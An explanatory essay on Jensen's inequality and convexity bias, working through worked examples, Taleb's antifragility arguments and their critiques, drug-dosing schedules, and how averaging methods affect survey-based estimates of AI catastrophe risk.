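# Convexity bias and Jensen's inequality: why average inputs mislead about outcomes

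## What Jensen's inequality says and when it applies

Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen, is a theorem about outcomes that, when plotted against an uncertain input, form a curve instead of a straight line. Putting the average input into the formula for such an outcome does not necessarily give the average outcome. Whether the curve bends upward or downward determines which of the two is larger. This matters in practice because budgets, forecasts and risk estimates often replace an uncertain quantity with a single number, called a point estimate, which is often an average.

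Suppose a game pays, in dollars, the square of the number rolled on a die. The average roll is 3.5, and the square of 3.5 is 12.25. But the six payments are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, and their average is 15.17. A player who valued the game by squaring the average roll would undervalue it by $2.92. Nassim Taleb used this example in *Antifragility* (2011). If the game instead pays the square root of the number, a player who used the average roll would overvalue it, because the square root of 3.5 is about 1.871, while the average of the six square roots is about 1.805.

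Sam Savage, who writes about decision-making under uncertainty, popularised the point as the "flaw of averages". His newspaper column *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2000) illustrated it with a statistician who drowned while fording a river that was three feet deep on average.

### The inequality and its proof

The expected value of an uncertain quantity X, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph, and concave if the line lies on or below it. Squaring is convex because its graph bends upward, the square root is concave because its graph bends downward, and a straight line is both. Where f has a second derivative (the rate at which its slope changes), that derivative is never negative for a convex function and never positive for a concave one.

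Jensen's inequality is then:

- for convex f, E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]);
- for concave f, E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]).

The convexity bias is the difference E[f(X)] − f(E[X]). It is positive or zero when f is convex and negative or zero when f is concave. Mathematicians usually call it the Jensen gap. "Convexity bias" is Taleb's term, from *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, where he also calls it the "philosopher's stone".

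The proof takes a few lines. Write μ for the mean E[X], and draw the tangent to the curve at μ. A convex curve never dips below its tangent, so for every x

f(x) ≥ f(μ) + f′(μ)(x − μ),

where f′(μ) is the slope at μ. Now average both sides over the possible values of X. The left side becomes E[f(X)]. On the right, the deviations X − μ average to zero, so the slope term vanishes and only f(μ) is left. That is the inequality. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, and the same steps give the reverse.

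For the squared die, the tangent at 3.5 is the line 7x − 12.25, and the proof is visible in the numbers:

| Roll | Payment (square) | Height of tangent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.25 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 22.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 36 | 29.75 | 6.25 |
| Average | 15.17 | 12.25 | 2.92 |

The tangent's average over all the rolls is 12.25, the payment at the average roll. The curve lies above the tangent at every roll, and the bias is the average gap between them.

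In *Sur les fonctions convexes et les inégalités entre les valeurs moyennes*, Jensen (1906) assumed only that the function's value midway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. He extended this inequality to four points, eight and so on by repeated halving, and to any number in between by padding the list with copies of its own mean. If the function is also continuous, the result extends to unequal weights. He applied it to the logarithm, which is concave, and recovered the classical result that the geometric mean of n positive numbers (the nth root of their product) never exceeds their arithmetic mean (the ordinary average). For 1 and 9, the geometric mean is 3 and the arithmetic mean is 5.

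Jensen had presented this work in a January 1905 lecture, believing that the main formula was new. He then found that Otto Hölder had proved it in 1889, and said so in an addendum to the published paper. Maligranda (1998), in *Why Hölder's Inequality Should Be Called Rogers' Inequality*, reproduces Hölder's proof, which requires the function to have a second derivative. Jensen's proof doesn't require one, so it also covers curves with corners, such as a fine that starts at a deadline. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Jensen inequality* credits Hölder with the version for a finite list of values and Jensen with the version for integrals, which handles inputs that vary continuously.

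The standard economic account of risk aversion also relies on the concave case. If each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, well-being is a concave function of wealth, and a sure $50 gives higher expected well-being than an even chance of $0 or $100.

### How large the bias is

The inequality gives only a direction. For the size, there is a simple approximation:

E[f(X)] − f(E[X]) ≈ ½ × f″(μ) × Var(X).

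Here f″(μ) is the second derivative at the mean, and Var(X) is the variance, the average squared distance of X from its mean. The formula extends the tangent argument by approximating the curve near μ with a parabola instead of a line.

The formula is exact for the squared die roll. The second derivative of x² is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives half of 2 times the variance of a die roll, which is 35/12, or 2.92. For the square root, the formula gives −0.056, and the true bias is −0.066. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) bounds the error by a quantity proportional to the largest third derivative, which measures how fast the curvature changes. The third derivative of x² is zero, so the formula has no error in that case.

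The bias therefore requires both a curved function and an uncertain input. It is zero if the function is a straight line or the input is known exactly. Doubling the input's standard deviation roughly quadruples the bias, because the bias is roughly proportional to the variance.

The approximation can fail badly when the curvature varies a lot across the plausible range. Take e^X, where X follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0. With variance 1, the formula gives a bias of 0.5, while the true value is 0.65. With variance 4, it gives 2, while the true value is 6.39. If the function has a corner, the formula can miss the bias entirely. Suppose a contractor owes $100 for each day of work beyond day 11, and the job will take either 8 days or 12, with equal probability. The average duration is 10 days, where there is no fine and no curvature, so the formula gives a bias of zero,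 but the average fine is $50.

A safer but less precise method uses the smallest and largest second derivatives, m and M, over the whole range. Mishra shows that the bias must lie between m/2 and M/2 times the variance. For the square root of the die roll, this puts the average payment between 0.025 and 0.365 below the payment at the average roll, a wide interval that still excludes zero.

People often try to account for uncertainty by running a calculation for a few scenarios, with average inputs inside each. This removes only part of the bias. *Jensen gaps and the decomposition principle* (Hu and Wang, 2026) splits the total bias into the bias from differences between the scenario averages and the average bias left inside the scenarios. Running the scenarios removes the first part. For example, if the die is divided into a low scenario (1 to 3, average 2) and a high one (4 to 6, average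 5), squaring the two averages gives 4 and 25, which average 14.5. This estimate recovers 2.25 of the missing 2.92, and the remaining 0.67 comes from the spread within each half.

### Sums, products and S-shaped curves

Many everyday calculations have no convexity bias. Expected values add, so a budget of twenty uncertain costs has the right expected total if each entry is the expected cost of that item. This holds even when the costs are related, for instance because they all depend on the price of fuel.

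Products need more care. For any two uncertain quantities,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of the product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If X and Y are independent, meaning that knowledge of one does not change the probabilities for the other, the covariance is zero and multiplying the averages gives the correct answer.

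If you roll two dice and multiply the numbers, the average product is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, so multiplying the averages introduces no bias, however uncertain each roll is. If you roll one die and square the number, the average is 15.17. The square is a product whose two factors always move together, and its average exceeds 12.25 by their covariance, which is the variance of the die, 2.92. If you multiply the number on top of a die by the number on the bottom, the average product is 9.33, which is 2.92 below 12.25, because opposite faces add up to seven and a high top means a low bottom. An analyst who multiplies average inputs should therefore check whether the inputs are related, since the number of uncertain factors does not by itself cause error.

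Division is different. Because 1/x is convex for positive x, the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages, even when the two quantities are independent. *Explicit Tracking of Uncertainty Increases the Power of Quantitative Rule-of-Thumb Reasoning*, a paper on estimation in cell biology, gives the example of a population made up of two kinds of entity with average abundances of 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing the first average by the total suggests that the first kind makes up 10 percent of the population. But the example assumes that each abundance has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) as large as its mean, which makes the expected share about 14.4 percent.

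An S-shaped curve is convex in its lower part and concave in its upper part, so Jensen's inequality gives no single direction for the whole curve. Suppose a project's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a standard S-shaped curve, where x measures the project's resources on some scale and is equally likely to be one unit above or below its average. If the average of x is −2, the chance of success at that average is 11.9 percent, but the average chance is 15.8 percent. If the average of x is 2, the figures are 88.1 and 84.2 percent, so the same uncertainty lowers the average chance. If the average of x is 0, both figures are 50 percent.

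Hu and Wang prove that the bias is non-negative for every distribution of the input only if the function is convex. If the function has even one concave stretch, some distribution will produce a negative bias. To apply the inequality, one therefore has to know where on the curve the input lies and how far it ranges, not just that the relationship is nonlinear. If the whole range falls within a convex or concave stretch, that stretch determines the direction of the bias, whatever the curve does elsewhere. In an example from the biology paper *Performance in a variable world*, an animal's body temperature alternates between 21°C at night and 31°C by day. The curve relating performance to temperature is concave over that range, so the animal performs worse on average than it would at a steady 26°C.

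### Means and medians

The median, the value with half the probability on each side, behaves differently from the mean. If there is one uncertain input and the function always rises, the median outcome is the outcome at the median input, because a rising function keeps values in the same order and the middle value stays in the middle.

Suppose an input is 1, 2 or 9 with equal probability, so its median is 2 and its mean is 4. The squares are 1, 4 and 81. Their median is 4, which is the square of the median input. But because squaring is a convex function, their mean is 28.67, far above 16, the square of the mean input.

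This is useful for finding the middle outcome, but it does not give the expected value. In the example, the median of 4 does not reflect the 81, which makes up most of the expected payment. The rule also fails when there are several inputs, even if the calculation only adds them. If two independent costs are each $0 with probability 60 percent and $10 with probability 40 percent, each has a median of $0. But the chance that both are zero is only 36 percent, so the median total is $10. The means, $4 each, correctly add up to the mean total of $8.

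A "best guess" may be a mean, a median or the most likely value, and these can be far apart in a skewed distribution. Someone who enters medians into a model and reads the result as an expected value can be wrong about it even if every formula is linear and the convexity bias is zero.

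## Taleb's argument: deficits, trial and error, and small probabilities

Taleb built a general argument on Jensen's inequality in chapter 19 and the technical appendix of *Antifragile* (2012). He calls something fragile if variability harms it, which means its response to whatever varies is concave, and antifragile if it gains from variability, which means its response is convex. He concludes that plans based on average inputs tend to be too optimistic, that research should rely on cheap trial and error, and that calculated odds of rare disasters are usually too low. Each conclusion needs premises beyond the inequality, and some of those premises are much weaker than others.

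### Average temperature and average traffic

In an example Taleb also used in his 2011 essay, a grandmother spends two hours at an average of 70°F. A steady 70°F would be pleasant, but an hour at 0°F and another at 140°F would give the same average and might kill her. Her health is a concave function of temperature, so nobody can judge her condition from the average alone.

Taleb (2012), in *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft of the preceding chapter, makes the same point about traffic. If 90,000 cars use a road in one hour and 110,000 in the next, traffic is much slower than with 100,000 cars in both. Beyond a certain density, each extra car adds more delay than the one before, and he estimates that 10 percent more cars can mean 50 percent more travel time. If a trip takes 40 minutes with 100,000 cars, 60 with 110,000 and 35 with 90,000, the average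 over the two uneven hours is 47.5 minutes, compared with 40 if traffic is even. The average driver's trip is slightly longer than 47.5 minutes because more people drive in the slower hour.

Travel time here is a convex function of the number of cars. Taleb treats traffic as a case of fragility because he counts travel time as a loss, and the negative of a convex function is concave.

Taleb calls a positive bias the philosopher's stone, after the substance that alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold, because the owner of a convex payoff gains from variability without knowing anything more about the input. He calls a negative bias the inverse philosopher's stone. The term "convexity bias" was already used in interest-rate derivatives, where it means the gap between the rates in futures and forward contracts (Pozdnyakov and Steele, 2009, *Convexity Bias in Eurodollar Futures Prices*).

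### The deficit example and the fragility test

In the appendix, *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a government expects unemployment to average 9 percent over three years, and its model forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. Unemployment has typically strayed from its average by one percentage point, so Taleb also gives the model's results for 8 and 10 percent:

| Unemployment | Budget balance (billions) | Change from the forecast |
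|---|---|---|
| 8% | −75 | +125 |
| 9% | −200 | 0 |
| 10% | −550 | −350 |

If 8 and 10 percent are equally likely, the expected balance is −312.5 billion, and the forecast at 9 percent is too optimistic by 112.5 billion. These numbers are illustrative. The size of the bias also depends on the probabilities. If 8, 9 and 10 percent are all equally likely, the expected balance is −275 billion and the bias shrinks to −75 billion. Taleb asserts that governments miss such effects, but finding out how nonlinear real budgets are requires data, which his example doesn't provide.

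For the general formula, he assumes that the model is right and that only the numbers put into it are in doubt, a situation known as parameter uncertainty. Write α for the uncertain parameter, ᾱ for its average and φ(α) for its probability density. The bias is

ω_A = ∫∫ f(x | α) φ(α) dα dx − ∫ f(x | ᾱ) dx.

Apart from the sum over outcomes x, this is the familiar E[f(α)] − f(E[α]). Taleb measures hidden fragility with a similar quantity, ω_B, which makes the same comparison only for outcomes below some threshold K, such as a loss that would bankrupt a bank.

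Both formulas require a probability distribution for α, which the analyst may not have. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, Taleb and Douady (2012) therefore proposed a shortcut that moves the input up and down by the same amount, averages the two results and divides that average by the result at the original input. For the deficit, this ratio, H, is 312.5 divided by 200, or 1.56. A ratio of 1 means there is no bias over the range tested. When the output is a loss, a ratio well above 1 means the point estimate understates the loss. Taleb and Douady advise repeating the test with larger moves, because a curve can change direction further out.

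Suppose a bank has estimated its losses for a 15 percent fall in the stock market. An examiner can ask for the same calculation at 10 and 20 percent. If the loss grows more from 15 to 20 percent than from 10 to 15, it is accelerating, and a deeper fall could be far worse than the original test suggested. Taleb and Douady mention Dexia, a bank that got into financial distress days after passing a stress test.

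Taleb and Douady argue that the test works even with a poor model, just as a faulty ruler can show that a child is growing even though it can't give the child's height. This is true if the model is wrong by a constant amount, which cancels when one subtracts the middle result from the average of the outer two, or by a constant proportion, which cancels in the ratio. But an error in the shape of the curve doesn't cancel, so a budget model made of straight lines will give H = 1 however steeply real deficits accelerate. Taleb and Douady concede that the test can't detect a variable that the model leaves out. They say that it outperforms stress tests and other standard risk measures, but give no data for the comparison.

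### Plans that run late

Taleb argues that fragile things generally respond nonlinearly to shocks. If a hundred light knocks did as much harm as one knock a hundred times as hard, ordinary use would have destroyed every coffee cup long ago. Anything breakable but still unbroken must therefore suffer disproportionately from large shocks. This argument is persuasive for cups and bridges, but it doesn't automatically apply to a budget or a schedule, which hasn't survived a history of small knocks.

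Taleb's example for schedules is his own flights between London and New York, which take about seven hours. He has arrived about 20 minutes early at best, but two or three hours late several times, and once more than two days late. He argues that uncertainty lengthens projects in the same way, and that psychologists who attribute overruns to planners' optimism have missed this.

The argument combines a convexity bias with a separate effect, skewness. A project that has to wait for several parallel tasks takes as long as the slowest, and the maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them. If two independent tasks each take 8 or 12 weeks with equal probability, each averages 10 weeks, but the slower of the two averages 11. Durations are also skewed because delays can be much longer than time savings, so a plan built from most likely durations instead of means tends to overrun even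 if the tasks are done one after another.

Taleb cites Bent Flyvbjerg's research on large projects, which found that percentage cost overruns on bridges and tunnels rise markedly with project size. Roads, which builders can complete in small segments, show no serious size effect. This fits the idea that large indivisible projects are fragile, though optimism may also contribute to the overruns.

Whether variation hurts may also depend on how people can respond to it. Assuming fixed prices, the economist David Ricardo argued that Portugal should specialise in wine and buy its cloth from Britain. In the appendix, Taleb objects that if the price of wine can rise or fall by 40 percent, the fall would do far more harm than the rise would do good. But the variation would benefit Portugal if it could switch to cloth, at a steady price of 1, whenever wine fell to 0.6, and return to wine whenever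 it rose to 1.4. If both wine prices were equally likely, Portugal would receive 1.2 on average, compared with 1 if it always made wine. Taleb's objection therefore relies on his premise that countries can't convert their resources quickly.

### Trial and error as an option

The freedom to switch is also central to Taleb's positive case. In *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), he describes a cook who adds a spice to hummus, tastes it, and keeps the change only if it improves the hummus. If x is the value of the change, the cook's payoff is max(x, 0), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Financial options have this kind of payoff because they give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to make a trade.

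Suppose x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average change is worth 0, but the average payoff is 0.5 because the cook discards the failures. If x is +2 or −2, the average payoff rises to 1, even though the average change is still worth 0. Doubling the spread doubles the bias here because max(x, 0) bends only at a single corner. On a smooth curve, it would roughly quadruple the bias.

Taleb's essay defines the convexity bias in two ways. In a footnote, it is the difference between the two sides of Jensen's inequality, E[max(x, 0)] − max(E[x], 0). In the main text, it is the difference between trial and error with a convex payoff and trial and error in which gains and losses count equally, E[max(x, 0)] − E[x]. The two definitions agree when the average x is zero or more. But suppose x is +1 or −3 with equal probability. The average payoff is 0.5 and the average x is −1, so the bias is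 0.5 by the footnote's definition and 1.5 by the main text's. The extra 1 is the average loss that people could avoid by never trying anything, and it is not an effect of uncertainty.

Taleb concludes that research funders should make each trial cheap, spread their money evenly over as many trials as possible, and back people who can change direction. They should also pay for negative results and keep plans short, with frequent chances to stop. He expects that one trial in a thousand may bring half of the total benefit, and that nobody can identify that trial in advance.

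A simple example shows the value of frequent exits. Suppose a project gains or loses 1 each year for five years, with equal probability. If the funder can keep each year's gain and discard each year's loss, the average total is 2.5. If the funder can only accept or discard the five-year sum, the average is 0.94, because bad years have already offset good ones. Taleb also says that many small trials have a higher expected return than one large one, but this requires a further assumption. If a trial's payoff is proportional to the money put into it, dividing the budget makes the result steadier but doesn't change its average. The average rises only if cheap trials succeed nearly as often as expensive ones, or bring in nearly as much.

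A more basic difficulty is that Jensen's inequality only compares the same payoff under more or less spread in its input. It does not show that a convex payoff is better than a different payoff with a higher mean. A trial that pays max(x, 0), where x is equally likely to be +1 or −1, returns 0.5 on average. If the trial costs 0.6, it loses 0.1 on average, so a project with a certain profit of 0.1 is better.

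Options usually cost something. In his *Book Review* of *Antifragile*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of an option to buy oil at $10 that costs $1. If oil rises to $110, the holder makes $99, and if it falls, no matter how far, the holder loses only $1. But this option is attractive mainly because its price is so low. If oil were equally likely to rise or fall by $100, the option would pay $50 on average, and no informed seller would sell it for $1.

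Taleb answers that research has no seller who loses when someone else gains. Critics had compared his proposal to buying lottery tickets. He replies that lotteries are artificial, with overpriced tickets and a known maximum prize, whereas discoveries have no known upper limit. He calls research a "free option" and adds that banks have done badly by betting against long shots. This is a fair answer to the lottery comparison, but laboratories and salaries cost money, and the average gain may not exceed that expense even if the largest possible gain is unknown. We can also learn little about discoveries from the banks' record, because it is evidence about financial crashes.

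The historical evidence is also weak. Taleb cites Gerhard Domagk and others, who found the first antimicrobial drugs through systematic trials (of dyes, in Domagk's case). These cases show that trial and error can succeed with little understanding of the biology, but comparing it with directed research would require counting the failures and costs of both. Taleb also presents a simulation in which convex tinkering far outpaces pure knowledge, but he doesn't report its settings, and other settings could presumably reverse the result.

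Evolution is another of his main examples. He writes that mutations have no downside and survive only if they are improvements. Alexander questioned this example, since animals in a constant 70-degree environment would become very good at living at 70 degrees. The payoff also depends on whether one measures it for the animal or the population, because a harmful mutation hurts the animal that carries it even if the population benefits from variety.

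### Small probabilities

The uncertain input can also be a parameter in a probability calculation. Suppose an analyst uses a normal distribution to find the chance of a "three-sigma" event, a value more than three standard deviations above the mean. The chance is about 1 in 740 if the standard deviation is known exactly, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it. If the true standard deviation is 5 percent higher than the estimate, the threshold is only 2.86 standard deviations above the mean and the chance is 58 percent higher. If it is 5 percent lower, the threshold is 3.16 standard deviations above the mean and the chance is 41 percent lower. The increase is larger than the decrease because the bell curve thins out so quickly.

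In the appendix, Taleb rounds these changes to +60 and −40 percent and concludes that the naive model underestimates the probability by about 20 percent. But if both errors are equally likely, the expected probability is only about 9 percent above the naive one. Taleb seems to have subtracted 40 from 60 without dividing by two.

He is right that the effect grows rapidly for rarer events. The table shows what the same 5 percent error does to the naive probability:

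| Event | Standard deviation 5% higher | 5% lower | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sigma | × 1.58 | × 0.59 | × 1.09 |
| Six sigma | × 5.6 | × 0.14 | × 2.9 |
| Ten sigma | × 110 | × 0.004 | × 55 |

Taleb gives a factor of more than a billion for ten-sigma events but doesn't state the size of the error, which would have to be about 30 percent.

This convexity exists only in the tails. With a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding a threshold is convex in the standard deviation only if the threshold is more than about 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. Closer to the mean, it is concave. For example, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than one standard deviation is 15.9 percent. If the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 25 percent higher or lower than estimated, the expected chance of exceeding that same threshold falls to 15.2 percent.

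Taleb adds that an estimate of an error has an error of its own, and so on. Averaging over all these layers gives a distribution with much fatter tails than the normal distribution. He says that on this reasoning an event like the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, supposedly expected once in a million years, would be expected once in 30 years. That is about 33,000 times as often, but Taleb (2012), in *Why We Don't Know What We Talk About*, puts the factor for Fukushima above 100,000. He shows no calculation for either number, and the answer depends heavily on the size of the error assumed at each layer. The direction of the effect is well founded if the original estimate is centred correctly. An analyst who deliberately chose a high standard deviation might already be overstating the risk.

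### Mixed curves and drug doses

Taleb and Douady emphasise that real responses are often convex in some ranges and concave in others, so they classify payoffs by their shape for both losses and gains. A payoff that is concave for losses and convex for gains still counts as fragile, because its losses can ruin the owner even if its convexity bias is positive. They call a payoff robust if it is convex for losses and concave for gains, like an S-shaped curve. An antifragile payoff must have both limited losses and gains that increase with variability.

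Medicine offers a chance to test the theory, since doctors can choose how much a dose varies. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, propose replacing two equal doses of a cancer drug with one of 120 percent and one of 80 percent, or even 140 and 60 percent, wherever the response favours unevenness. One of their sample curves has an effect of 100/(1 + (10/x)^10) at dose x. It is convex up to a dose of about 9.8 and concave above that. The average effect of the two doses is then:

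| Average dose | Equal doses | 120% and 80% | 140% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.7 | 20.5 | 37.9 |
| 13 | 93.2 | 79.3 | 53.7 |

The same uneven schedule doubles the effect at the lower average dose and reduces it at the higher one. Taleb and West add that for tumours, the relevant curve relates the dose to the growth rate, because surviving cells keep multiplying between doses. Their paper is theoretical, but it cites earlier experiments, including one in which weekly doses of a drug reduced tumours in mice with lung cancer more than daily doses with the same total.

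West's group later measured the curves directly in a lung cancer cell line, according to Mathematical Oncology, a website on mathematical models of cancer. Cells that had evolved resistance generally had more concave response curves than untreated cells. In this work concavity favours the 120 and 80 percent schedule, which is consistent with the sample curve above if the response is the cells' survival and not the drug's effect. Steady doses should therefore work better at first, and uneven doses may work better once resistance has developed.

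West, Desai, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary antifragile therapy*, then compared steady dosing with high-and-low dosing in animals, and report that the results confirmed the predictions from the curves. This is good evidence that measured curvature can help choose a schedule for a particular drug and tumour. Responses in patients may be harder to predict. *Antifragile Therapy*, an earlier preprint from the group, acknowledges that alternative schedules that did better in cell cultures, animals or simulations have failed in the clinic several times.

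## Estimates of AI catastrophe: does uncertainty lower the risk?

Taleb's calculation for rare events implies that uncertainty about a model's parameters usually raises the chance of a disaster. In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, argued the opposite about AI. He said that people who multiply their best guesses for each step towards an AI catastrophe overestimate the risk, because they ignore how uncertain each guess is. He took his method from a paper on extraterrestrial life, where uncertainty has an enormous effect, which Jensen's inequality explains. But that effect does not carry over to the average risk of an AI catastrophe.

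### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the vast number of places where civilisations could arise and the lack of any sign of a civilisation beyond our own. Astronomers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of habitable planets with life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a point estimate for each factor.

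"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example in which the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine factors. If each factor is 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 civilisations on average. The chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^−44. If each factor is instead drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 0.2, it still averages 0.1, so the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But the chance that the galaxy has none rises to 21.45 percent.

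If the expected number is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^−N, which is a convex function. It is 1 when N is zero, drops steeply, and is practically zero once N reaches about 20. If N were equally likely to be 0 or 200, it would average 100, but the galaxy would be empty half the time. The nine uncertain factors have a similar effect. They put N below about 9 in half of all cases, and a few cases with N above 1,000 raise the average to 100.

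For a more realistic estimate, Sandberg and his co-authors collected published values for each factor in the Drake equation, then repeatedly picked one value per factor at random and multiplied them. The results had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30 percent were below 1.

### Three averages from one survey

This method requires a model that multiplies several uncertain numbers. To apply it to AI, *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) uses a model from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith split the path to an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to about 10 percent.

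Bates adapted the steps to a slightly different question, the risk from an out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities) once someone has built one. He surveyed 42 readers of three online forums where people discuss AI risk:

| Step, given all the steps above it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
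| Systems with the intended goals are much harder to build than flawed but attractive ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% |

Each average in the table is a geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. To average n answers, Bates multiplied their odds, took the nth root of the product and converted the result back to a probability.

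Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65 percent, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6 percent. About half the products were below 3 percent, while about one in 20 were 50 percent or higher. Bates used 1.6 percent as his headline figure but stressed that the whole distribution mattered more than any single number.

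The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Why the average risk does not fall

Bates explained the low figure by saying that high and low answers don't cancel out. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and even a sixth step at 100 percent can't raise that. This explains well why most of the products are low, but it doesn't apply to their mean. If a step that everyone puts at 60 percent is really equally likely to be 20 or 100 percent, the final risk becomes either a third or five thirds of what it was, and the average is unchanged.

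Bates drew the answer for each step independently, so by the product rule the mean of his simulation should equal the product of the steps' means. When a commenter asked him to check, he multiplied the arithmetic means of the six steps and got 9.74 percent, almost the same as the 9.65 percent from the simulation. He attributed the small difference to missing survey answers.

The three figures therefore differ because they use different averages. The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers very close to 0 or 100 percent. Many answers about individual steps were close to 100 percent, so this method raised the averages for the steps, and multiplying them gave 18.7 percent instead of 9.74 percent. Many of the final products were close to zero, so averaging them the same way gave a lower figure, 1.6 percent.

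The parallel with the Fermi paradox fails because the chance of an empty galaxy is a curved function of N, the number of civilisations, whereas the uncertain quantity in Bates's model is already the probability of the outcome. If the risk is p in some possible worlds and q in others, the overall risk is the average of p and q, weighted by how likely each kind of world is. This average is linear in p and q, so Jensen's inequality introduces no bias.

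An AI risk model can also be curved in ways that Carlsmith's six steps are not. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a hazard rate that accumulates over time. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−H. This function is concave, so uncertainty about H lowers the probability below its value at the average H.

Several commenters on Bates's essay objected to its headline figure of 1.6 percent. One pointed out that 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35 percent. These worlds alone contribute at least 0.35 × 7.6 percent, or 2.66 percent, to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6 percent.

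Ross Rheingans-Yoo proposed a case with two coin flips. If a fair coin lands heads, you flip a second coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, and if it lands tails, you flip one that lands heads 1 percent of the time. The chance that the second flip is heads is 50 percent. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is just under 10 percent for heads and the same for tails, but the chances of heads and tails must add up to 100 percent. Bates replied that he had averaged odds, and the geometric mean of odds does give 50 percent here.

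But this agreement depends on the symmetry of the example. In a second case from Rheingans-Yoo, a bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 or 49 percent. The arithmetic mean is 25 percent, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9 percent, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly turn the bet down.

The same issue arises in newer work on the Fermi paradox. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, simulate the chance that Earth would have received an alien signal during the roughly 65 years in which it could have detected one. They report that the median chance is below 42 percent across a wide range of assumptions, even if habitable planets are common. We would need the mean to get an overall chance of contact from such a simulation.

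### Steps that move together

The product rule requires independent steps, and the steps towards a catastrophe may not be. If it is hard to give an AI system the right goals, for example, it may also be hard to stop the system once it misbehaves. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has a probability of either 10 or 90 percent, with equal chance:

| | Possible risks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
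|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Moving together | 1%, 81% | 41% | 17% |

Multiplying point estimates of 50 percent for the two steps gives a risk of 25 percent, which is correct if the steps are independent. If they are positively correlated, the point estimates understate the risk by their covariance, which is 16 percentage points here. Uncertainty then raises the average risk, contrary to Bates's conclusion.

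*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an extreme example in which an AI agent must complete two steps, and a single coin flip decides whether each one succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, the agent succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the agent never succeeds. Multiplying the two steps' success rates gives 25 percent in both cases.

Bates acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". When he kept each respondent's six answers together instead of mixing them, the arithmetic mean of the products was 17.3 percent and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3 percent. Mixing the answers had cut the arithmetic mean by almost half. Some of the correlation may only reflect temperament, since an optimist may give low answers throughout. But if it reflects real links between the steps, mixing the answers removes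 information that a risk estimate needs.

### Pooling forecasters

The geometric mean of odds has a better justification when the numbers are forecasts from different people. It is externally Bayesian, which means that if the forecasters agree about how strongly new evidence should shift the odds, pooling their forecasts before or after they update gives the same result. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. The geometric mean of odds was also more accurate than the arithmetic mean when the statistician Ville Satopää and his co-authors compared several methods on 69 geopolitical questions, with about 1,300 forecasters.

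The right way to combine experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. In an example from the post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert puts a risk at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2 percent. If exactly one expert has the right model and you don't know which, the chance of the event is 5.5 percent. If both have considered all the arguments and each knows something the other doesn't, 3.2 percent may be the better forecast.

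This doesn't justify the 1.6 percent figure, because the 5,000 simulated forecasts are artificial combinations of answers, not 5,000 people's considered views. Bates also asked his respondents directly for the overall risk, and pooling those answers by the same method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 23.2 percent.

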